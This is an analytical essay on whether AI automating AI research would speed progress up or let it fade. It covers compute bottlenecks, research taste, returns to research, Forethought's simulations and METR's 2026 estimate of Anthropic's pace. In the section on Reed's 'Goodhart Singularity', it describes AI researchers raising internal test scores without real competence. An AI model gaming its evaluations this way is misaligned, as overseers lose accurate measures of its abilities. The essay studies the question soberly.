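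An experiment would give a clearer answer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. If teams given more of both make much more progress, but teams given more of only one make hardly any more, the inputs are complements. This would be expensive, and few companies would want to leave good researchers short of chips for a study. Varying the amount of AI labour would be cheaper than reassigning people.

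The cheapest proposal is a survey asking managers to estimate how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling is too small a change to settle the question. With a = 0.5, twice the researchers would make progress 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0, and 1.38 times as fast if ρ is −0.4. No manager could tell these apart, yet a ρ of 0 implies no ceiling on the speed-up from adding researchers, while a ρ of −0.4 implies a ceiling of about 6. With 30 times the labour, the figures are 5.5 and 3.2, which a good experiment might distinguish. This is a strong reason to use AI labour in the experiment, since no laboratory can hire 30 times as many people for a trial.

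Researchers could test the idea of frontier experiments directly by taking improvements that worked in small training runs and measuring how many still work, and how well, in runs 100 or 10,000 times as large. Only a few companies have enough chips to do this at the largest sizes.

Until someone runs such tests, METR's finding of no clear compute bottleneck at Anthropic in October 2026 gives little support to either side. At a labour uplift of 4, the formula gives similar speed-ups whether ρ is 0 (2.0) or −0.4 (1.8).

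## Whether skill at coding extends to research judgement and other fields

A superhuman coder that can't choose experiments gives research a one-time speed-up. Once coding takes almost no time, an even better coder adds little, so progress stays at its new pace or slows down as researchers use up the easy improvements. For the pace to keep rising without many more chips, AI has to get better at choosing experiments too.

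Choosing experiments well also partly makes up for the shortage of chips, because a team that can test only four of its twenty ideas gains a lot from knowing which four are best.

### How forecasters model research taste

AI Futures Project expects better research taste to drive most of a software intelligence explosion, if there is one. Its December 2025 model calculates research effort by multiplying the number of experiments a company can run by the average value of each. Faster coding raises only the number of experiments, whereas better taste raises their average value and so still helps when every chip is in use.

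The model measures taste against the spread among human researchers. The median researcher scores 1. Someone with better taste than 99.9% of researchers, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, scores 3.7. This person's experiments are worth 3.7 times as much as the median researcher's on average, so each standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5.

| Researcher | Standard deviations above the median | Value of each experiment |
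|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 1 |
| Better than about five in six | 1 | 1.5 |
| Best at the company in the earlier example | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Better than 99.9% | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher at that company | 7.5 | About 24 |

The model also includes an upper limit on taste, which would lower the last figure somewhat. That figure would still be far beyond any human evidence, and it can't come only from choosing successful experiments more often. If one in ten of the median researcher's experiments leads to an improvement, choosing perfectly would make experiments ten times as valuable. To reach 24, the AI would also have to think of experiments more valuable than the ones people try, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

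In the model, AI's research taste improves by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows tenfold. The forecasters based the rate on how quickly AI passed through the human range at other tasks. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a guess of about 1.2 standard deviations, with huge error bars. At that rate, an AI with median taste would need about 120 times as much effective compute to match the best researcher at the example company. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in the earlier example, that would take a little over two years, or less if automated coding had already sped up progress. With Kokotajlo's settings, AI reaches median taste at about the time it makes coding ten times as fast.

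Better research taste leads to better AI, which in turn has better taste. In the model's median case, each doubling of software efficiency makes experiments about 19% more valuable, but keeping up the same pace takes about 24% more research effort. Taste alone therefore can't keep progress accelerating in this case, and each doubling of AI's boost to research takes 20% longer than the one before. The two figures are close enough that plausible changes to them reverse the result, and the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

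METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats research taste and coding as one skill. Its model can therefore estimate when AI will automate research, but not what happens afterwards, when superhuman taste might make AI development far more efficient.

### The argument from mathematics

Coding already takes some judgement. An engineer with a crashing training run has to guess which of ten causes is most likely, find a quick way to test the guess, and decide what the result means. Research might be the same skill applied to bigger questions, in which case AI could learn it by practising on longer and longer projects.

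The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues from AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel, who earlier in the year thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, now expects it by 2030 and thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Lifland and colleagues similarly expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

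The philosopher Toby Ord points out that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel accepts this but concludes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

Patel also thinks AI research needs them less. Mathematicians mostly want to understand something, and they care about many conjectures only because a proof might lead to new theory. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, so working through a long list of narrow questions would be worth much more to the company than to mathematicians.

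Patel's example is the transformer. Its central mechanism, attention, lets a network pass information between distant words and train on many words in parallel. Many researchers knew about attention before the transformer appeared in 2017, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system that never gets tired and knows every neighbouring field might find many combinations of known ideas that people have missed.

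We know which combination worked only with hindsight, though, and a researcher in 2015 had many other promising ones to try. A mathematical AI can also try thousands of proofs and have a computer check each one using little computing power, while checking a new network design takes chips and often days of training. Good guesses therefore matter more in AI research than in mathematics, even if the final answer is just as clear. The progress in mathematics is strong evidence that AI can solve hard problems that people have already defined, but weaker evidence that it can tell which training run is worth the money.

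### How much of AI research can be scored

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) lists several ways to score AI progress automatically. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which is what pretraining tries to improve. They can also measure how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or count the open mathematical problems it solves. Another test is whether an AI that has seen only texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

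Cindy Wu, one of the critics, objected that defining a good measure is most of the work. The data filter in the earlier example would have counted as a success on an automatic score, because the loss in mathematics showed up only when the researcher thought to look for it. An AI that makes hundreds of changes a day could accumulate many small losses that its tests don't cover.

Patel replies that improvements in learning methods are usually general, so they show up in many tests. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, and it also worked well for predicting ordinary text and generating images. Researchers first trained reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the same methods now help in many other fields. A change that raises the score on one test by exploiting a flaw in that test is unlikely to raise scores on twenty unrelated tests.

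Wu also raised the problem of data. To find out what had improved pretraining, Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better ways of generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

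This reply works less well for the training that comes after pretraining. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the blogger invertedpassion (2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that sells practice environments to AI companies. To teach a model to handle a cross-border company buyout, for example, a supplier hires a specialist in such deals to design the documents, the task and the marking rules. AI can speed up parts of this, such as interviewing the specialist, but someone still has to know what a good buyout looks like.

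### How good AI judgement was in 2026

In 2026, AI agents did best at research when they could score their own results quickly, as in Anthropic's safety project on small models. They did worse in *MLS-Bench*, where they had to ration their compute. Claude's success on Anthropic's most open-ended problems is better evidence of research judgement, but staff had already chosen the problems.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested judgement more directly by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the better proposal at least two points higher.

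| Who chose | Agreement with the researcher's choice |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Weakest model | About 41% |
| Claude Fable 5, low reasoning effort | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum reasoning effort | 60% |
| Other experienced researchers, estimated | 77% |

Fable 5 was the only model to do better than chance, and only narrowly. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though their instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Some models also changed their preferences considerably when the two proposals swapped places.

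The human results show why taste is hard to teach. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time on proposals written for the same question, barely better than chance. The 77% applies only to pairs where somebody saw a clear difference. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so a model could disagree with the researchers and be right. Safety research is also harder to score than capabilities research, so AI might learn to choose good capabilities experiments before it passes this test.

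### Whether training can teach taste

Sceptics think this weakness comes from how companies train models. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Coding suits this method because automatic tests can score each attempt. Research is harder to score because it often starts without a clear goal. A result on a small model also may not hold for a large one, so the correct score may not be known until months later, after an expensive training run. The wait can be far longer for new concepts. In an interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discussed breakthroughs whose value takes a century to become clear.

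The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026) that he expected superhuman coding assistants to help bring a year or more of rapid progress. But he found it unclear which tasks models would master next outside code and command-line work.

Supporters can answer that AI companies already own much suitable training material. A laboratory with records of 10,000 past experiments could show a model each plan, ask it to predict the result, and score the prediction immediately. The records include failures, which researchers rarely publish, and some cover full-scale runs. Training on them could teach a model the judgement of an experienced employee. It would work less well for new kinds of research, because lessons from past experiments go out of date as methods change.

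More thinking may also make up for weak instincts. Fable 5 gained 12 points on *TASTE* from extra reasoning alone, and an AI that runs quickly can think about every experiment for what would be weeks of human time. None of the other models improved consistently with more reasoning, so this is only one encouraging case. Still, AI can be useful without having better taste than the best researcher. A company that relies on hundreds of people with ordinary taste would gain if AI made slightly better choices than they do, and it could leave the biggest decisions to its best scientists.

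### From AI research to everything else

An AI that is superhuman at AI research is not yet a superintelligence, which would also have to excel at selling, governing and designing weapons. Most versions of the argument assume that the other skills follow quickly. Redwood Research, for example, supposes that AI begins 0.5 standard deviations below the best humans in AI research and 1 standard deviation below them in other research. A millionfold increase in effective compute would then add 7.2 standard deviations in both, so AI's lead over the best humans would be only 0.5 standard deviations smaller in other research than in AI research.

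Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) argues that most skills won't improve this way. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Reed imagines AI researchers improving their successors inside a data centre, guided only by the company's own tests. The scores rise and the AI looks more and more like a superintelligence, but it performs disappointingly on real work.

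Reed's main reason is that learning a skill takes practice, and for most skills the internet contains advice and commentary but no record of anyone doing the work. Training on this text is like training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. Code is an exception, because the text is the work itself. Reed asks how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed, and thinks AI companies are in roughly that position for most other jobs.

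Reed argues that simulated practice doesn't solve the problem because AI researchers can't build a realistic simulation of a job they don't understand. Some of the necessary information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody can look up how customers will respond to a new product, since many of them don't know yet. Reed compares this to spending weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, only to find the plan useless a few minutes after meeting the other players.

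The usual reply is that better AI researchers would invent learning methods that need much less data. Kokotajlo, writing for AI Futures Project, thinks the two most plausible limits of current AI are that it uses data inefficiently and can't keep learning on the job. But automating AI research may not require overcoming either limit, and Kokotajlo expects both to be solved soon after AI has sped up that research.

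Reed answers that efficient learning is no help when there is no data, and that AI researchers couldn't tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems. The second point seems too strong. Patel's unfamiliar video games could test learning itself, and a company could also keep whole subjects out of a model's training and measure how quickly the model learns them. On the first point, a new manager also starts with no data on their company and learns on the job. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could do the same.

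Reed's argument still applies to how long this takes. If 1,000 copies of an AI each spend a month selling software and share what they learn, they collect over 80 years of sales experience. But a thousand copies can't get the result of a three-year drug trial any sooner, and they can practise winning national elections only as often as countries hold them. An AI company could therefore reach superhuman skill quickly in fields with fast feedback and much more slowly elsewhere. Reed accepts that superintelligence is possible but expects it to come through wide use of AI in the economy, where many people would see it coming.

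### Broad automation

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* also predicts gradual and visible change, for economic reasons. From 1988 to 2022, American output per hour of work grew about 1.9% a year. Epoch AI attributes about 0.4 percentage points of that, roughly a fifth, to research and development, and about half to workers having more equipment. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. The largest gains should therefore come from automating ordinary work, even if AI can do research.

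Epoch AI also expects AI to automate ordinary jobs before researchers' jobs, because research requires so many different skills. It judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples. By the time AI could do all of these tasks, it could probably do most other jobs too.

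This is a good argument about medicine, but AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, and much of that work is code. In late 2026 their work was changing faster than many ordinary jobs. Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work, while Patel still couldn't use GPT-6 as a video editor. The growth figures also don't show where an AI company would use its best AI first. A company might expect nearly all its future revenue to come from ordinary work and still start with research, because a better model would earn more in every market.

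The broad-automation view is more convincing about what happens after AI research speeds up. In an interview with Patel, its defenders Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. If they are right, a company could have a superb AI researcher for years before the rest of the economy changed as much as AI research had.

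Even so, Erdil doesn't dismiss a fast explosion. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that in November 2026, Erdil put the chance of one that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

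## Whether AI improving AI speeds up or fades out

If AI could do a researcher's whole job, including choosing experiments, better software would also mean a bigger research staff. A company that halved the computing power each AI researcher needs could run twice as many on the same chips. But because of diminishing returns, each improvement takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up if the staff grows faster than the work required, and fades if the staff grows more slowly.

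In a March 2025 analysis for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a hypothetical company that has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the company can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. If the three doublings instead take two, three and 4.5 papers, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the number of researchers, so progress speeds up.

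### The doubling rule

The returns to software research, written r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research done so far makes software four times as good. A "doubling" of software is any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. This definition covers both smarter AI and AI that needs less compute to run, though nobody has a reliable way to convert one kind of gain into the other.

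The rule for the speed of progress follows in three steps:

1. For software to double, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before.
2. After each doubling, the AI researchers get through twice as much work per month.
3. Dividing the work by the speed, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

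If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table shows other values of r for a company whose first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | Unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 months | 25 months | Never finished |
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 10 months | Never finished |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 11 days | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
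| 2 | 0.71 | 1.3 days | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as good. The last column follows from the rule, though it looks absurd. When r is 2, the doublings take 1 month, 0.71 months, 0.5 months and so on, and their total never exceeds about 3.4 months, however many there are. Taken literally, the rule means that a company that started on 1 January would have infinitely good software by mid-April.

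That can't happen, because r can't stay above 1 forever. There is some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and at that limit r is zero. Chan and colleagues add that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, and that economists have checked this kind of formula only against growth of a few per cent a year. So we can use the rule to tell whether progress speeds up at first, but not how far it goes. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the limit to lie just above human ability, since humans are only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science.

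Progress can be fast for a while even if it is fading. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings make software about 30 times better in ten months. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this to a year of recent progress from software and hardware combined, except that the AI would already be good enough to replace its researchers.

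### Where the estimates of r come from

Researchers can estimate r today because people have been improving software for years. If software doubles every year while cumulative effort doubles every two years, r is 2. The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI compared gains in training efficiency with the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4.

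Eth and Davidson also report Epoch AI's central estimates of r for computer chess (0.8), linear programming (1.1), the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs (1.6) and programs that solve logic problems (3.5). Their own estimate for algorithms in general is cruder. The typical family of algorithms improved by 28% a year while the number of American programmers grew by about 7%, which gives an r of 4. They advise treating that figure with a lot of caution.

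For AI software as a whole, they put r between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a company whose chips stay fixed, because researchers made the past gains while computing power was growing quickly. That range allows either a fade (r below 1) or an explosion (r above 1). Later estimates cited by Chan and colleagues have central values from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but in two of them the 90% range extends below 1, so they don't settle the question either.

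The number of researchers is also a poor measure of effort. If a growing field hires less able people, effort grows more slowly than headcount, and the true r is higher than the estimate. If much of the progress came from people in neighbouring fields, the estimate could be wrong in either direction.

In August 2025, Forethought tried to turn the image-recognition figure into one for fully automated AI research:

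| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models smarter, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after pretraining count too | 4 |
| The compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger machines with easy improvements to find | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI research is automated | 1.2 |

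Without the first adjustment, the later steps give an r of about 0.6, and progress fades. Forethought chose a multiplier of 2 for this adjustment, based on small machine-learning experiments that suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. Whether an explosion could happen on fixed chips therefore depends heavily on how much more a smarter researcher contributes than an extra one, which is very hard to measure before such AI exists.

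### The time needed to train each new model

The doubling rule assumes that a discovery helps the AI researchers as soon as they make it. But many discoveries help only once the company has trained a new model, and a large training run can take three months. In the table's example where r is 2, all ten doublings together take little more than three months.

Eth and Davidson suggest the two workarounds already mentioned: continuing to improve an existing model and using efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain for making the model better. Companies would have a strong reason to do this, since a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished.

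Efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also make the model more capable. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, estimates how much retraining slows the explosion. If the first training run lasts 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the other assumptions are very extreme. With a first run of 30 days, it takes about twice as long and more than seven months. Retraining slows the acceleration in these calculations but doesn't stop it. The calculations assume that training runs get steadily shorter, but companies have so far mostly used their efficiency gains to build better models.

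New models also need new data. Companies now improve their training data by paying experts and turning human-written software into practice tasks. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this requirement will slow the explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce better examples than people can. The argument is good for code and mathematics, where a computer can pick out the best attempts, but weaker for work that is hard to score.

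### How big the explosion would be

Forethought's August 2025 paper combines these pieces in a simulation. It begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are just as capable and think 30 times as fast. The company never gets any more chips, and it never pauses for safety checks or legal advice. Forethought ran the simulation many times, each time drawing four numbers at random from these ranges:

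| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the number of times the pace doubles if the AI workforce doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last row makes the pace of progress change much more slowly in the simulation than under the simple rule. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the pace of research, because they duplicate one another's work and share the same chips. With p at 0.3, it raises the pace by only 23%. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, so progress still accelerates only if r is above 1. At an r of 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last instead of 89%, so the pace of progress doubles after 20 doublings of software instead of six.

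As software nears its limits, r falls towards zero. With the middle value of r, progress speeds up at first, then starts to slow by the time training has become a few thousand times more efficient.

Forethought uses this simulation to estimate a roughly 60% chance of three years' AI progress in one year and a 20% chance of ten years' progress in one. These are years of combined progress from chips and software. Forethought assumes that each has contributed half of recent progress, so six years of software progress alone would count as three years of combined progress.

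Most of the 60% comes from the guess about the initial speed-up. If progress jumped to a new pace and then stayed there, software would advance six years in one whenever the jump was at least sixfold, and 60% of Forethought's draws are that large. The table makes the same comparison for its other results:

| Progress | Chance in the simulation | Chance if the pace never changed after the initial jump |
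|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 10% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

In the first row, the runs that accelerate and the runs that fade roughly cancel out over a year. The feedback loop matters much more for the extreme outcomes. Someone who doubts that AI would initially speed up research more than about fivefold should therefore put the chance of three years of AI progress in one year well below 60%, even if they accept all of Forethought's claims about r.

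The room for improvement matters most for the ten-year results, and Forethought admits that its estimate involves a lot of guesswork. It assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime of learning, so matching the brain would be a 10,000-fold gain. It then adds a further gain of between 10,000-fold and 10-billion-fold, because people learn from limited and badly organised data with brains that evolution never optimised for research. Epoch AI has found that matching GPT-2 became 100 times more efficient in three years, but it has found no example of a much larger gain over any period.

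The simulation holds the number of chips constant, which makes it too cautious, since a real company would keep buying more. But earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements before the simulation begins, so the remaining ones would be harder to find.

### Why a coder alone may not keep progress accelerating

The doubling rule changes if AI does only part of the work, because better software doesn't produce more human researchers. Suppose AI does the coding, and each doubling of software doubles the amount of coding but multiplies total research effort by only 2^0.5, or about 1.4, instead of 2. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 0.5) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2, instead of above 1. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 26% longer than the last.

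Even that overstates the coder's effect, because a better coder adds almost nothing once code takes almost no effort to produce. Only the human workforce then matters, and each doubling takes 78% longer than the last. Research can therefore become several times faster with a superhuman coder and still slow down from that new pace. To avoid this, AI has to keep taking over more of the research. As its share of the work rises from half to all, the r needed for acceleration falls from 2 to 1.

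Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition in the economics paper they first published in July 2026. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no people, chips or data. To test for it, they multiply three numbers:

- **The return to research.** This is the percentage gain in software efficiency from 1% more research effort. It resembles r, but the effort includes compute as well as labour.
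- **The response of research to AI.** This is the percentage gain in research effort when AI becomes 1% more capable.
- **The response of AI to software.** This is the percentage gain in capability when software becomes 1% more efficient.

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. A superhuman coder raises the second number while code is scarce, but the number falls again once code is plentiful.

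AI could cause a temporary acceleration, which the paper calls a "growth spurt", if it improves only part of the training process. Say two stages of training use 50 units of compute each, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Making it 100 times as efficient cuts the total only to 50.5, and no further progress on that stage can bring it below 50. Growth spurts also end when a method reaches its limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, a superhuman coder can at most double its speed.

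There is some evidence that AI agents use up easy improvements quickly. METR tested an agent on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human participants need roughly $2,500 of labour for each further 1% of speed. The agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but it had nearly stopped finding new ones after a few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging fruit. If that is right, paying for more of the same AI labour won't sustain an acceleration, and a company has to wait for a model that can find harder improvements. The NanoGPT result comes from a single run, so it can't show how much further each new model gets.

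### How near current systems are

To estimate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Judging from past models, gaining one point takes about 15% more effective compute. With a fixed number of chips, all of that increase has to come from better software. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so 15% better software takes about 15% more research effort. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point gain therefore has to make research about 15% more productive.

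Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, AI gave engineers little or no measurable speed-up. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated for Mythos Preview, their productivity has grown by about 9% per point, compounded. If it had grown by 15% per point, they would now be more than nine times as productive.

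The true average is probably below 9% per point, because staff tend to overestimate their gains and the fourfold figure covers only labour. If labour and compute contribute equally to research, quadrupling labour only doubles research effort, which works out to a little over 4% per point.

But an average can also hide a recent rise. Anthropic's staff reported twice as much uplift from Mythos Preview as from Claude Opus 4.6. If those two models are less than five points apart, that step alone was above the threshold, at least before correcting for compute and exaggeration. In a METR note, two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

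The condition also leaves out money. A company with better AI earns more, buys more chips and trains still better AI, so progress could keep accelerating even if software alone couldn't sustain it. This loop is slower because it depends on customers, investors and chip factories.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement in the next round of development, and when it is below 1, the effect of each improvement dies away. No one can tell whether a company has crossed this threshold from how fast it is moving. AI progress can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration, just as an epidemic can be growing while there are still few cases. Progress can also be very fast without being self-amplifying, for example because a company has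 bought a lot of chips.

### The dispute over past software progress

All these calculations depend on how fast software has improved, and estimates of that rate differ widely. The table shows what each estimate would mean for the threshold if research effort tripled each year and the rest of the calculation stayed the same.

| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
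|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5x (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3x (pretraining) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5x (all methods) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10x (all methods) | 2.1 | 7% |

At 10x a year, the threshold falls to 7%, and even the average of 9% since early 2025 is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. At 2.5x, the gain in AI's usefulness per point has to be twice that average. The two estimates that cover all methods are more relevant, because AI researchers would work on more than pretraining, but they are also the furthest apart. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, because companies now spend much more on AI labour, which would raise every threshold in the table.

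Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure software progress. They usually can't observe it directly, so they estimate how much extra compute alone should have improved models and credit the rest of the improvement to software. This works if a new method saves the same share of compute at every size. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6-fold to 26-fold in larger training runs. Researchers comparing the two designs at the larger size would credit software with the full 26-fold gain, although a company that never bought more chips would have gained only 6-fold.

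An estimate of r from a period when compute was growing fast is therefore probably too high for a company with a fixed supply of chips. In the most extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, better methods do nothing until a company has enough compute to use them. AI researchers could then invent excellent algorithms for years with no effect on the models they can train.

Image recognition gives a rough idea of the size of the error. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI found a doubling every 16 months, but it tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, which leaves out gains that appear only in larger systems. Forethought used the ratio between those two figures to reduce its estimate of r from 3 to 1.7. Nobody has a comparable correction for today's language models. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies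 for the data to make one, including measurements of the same improvements at several model sizes.

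## How fast AI progress as a whole is moving

AI companies hold most of the data needed for these calculations. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR look at some of its data. METR's assessment, published on 5 November, is the closest outsiders have come to measuring overall acceleration.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people work on the estimate for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models. METR didn't ask to try those models and wasn't given access to them. It took no payment, though it used Anthropic's AI for free during the work.

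Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, with 1.3x or 3x unsurprising |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
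| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4x |

The 95% interval in the second row understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. An index also needs an assumption about how much harder the newest solved problems are than the old ones. If they are much harder, recent models have improved more. Changing that assumption produces the range in the third row, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

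METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's early scores may have understated its models' ability, in which case some of the later rise was not real improvement. Or other developers may have tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic did, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

The result depends a lot on the unreleased models. Without them, a reader could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including the unreleased models rules this out and raises the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. A jump may still explain part of the increase. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, also fits quite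 well.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. That removes an explanation that had looked plausible in the spring, when Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have trained Mythos with an unusually large amount of compute.

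According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR in an interview that some experiments once didn't seem worth a day or two of coding, but that with AI people now test far more ideas. This is the second step of the argument for an explosion, and it is happening before anyone has a superhuman coder. But another employee said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

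In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with the first acceleration, because agents weren't good enough then, so perhaps the second came from the same improvement in training, which Anthropic made a year later.

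This fits Epoch AI's finding that three of four measures of AI capability accelerated across the industry, apparently because of reasoning models. It would also help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4x when all developers are included, since the baseline then includes OpenAI's faster period. It agrees with METR about late 2025 but disagrees about why progress was still fast in October 2026. METR's reasons for crediting AI are mostly secret.

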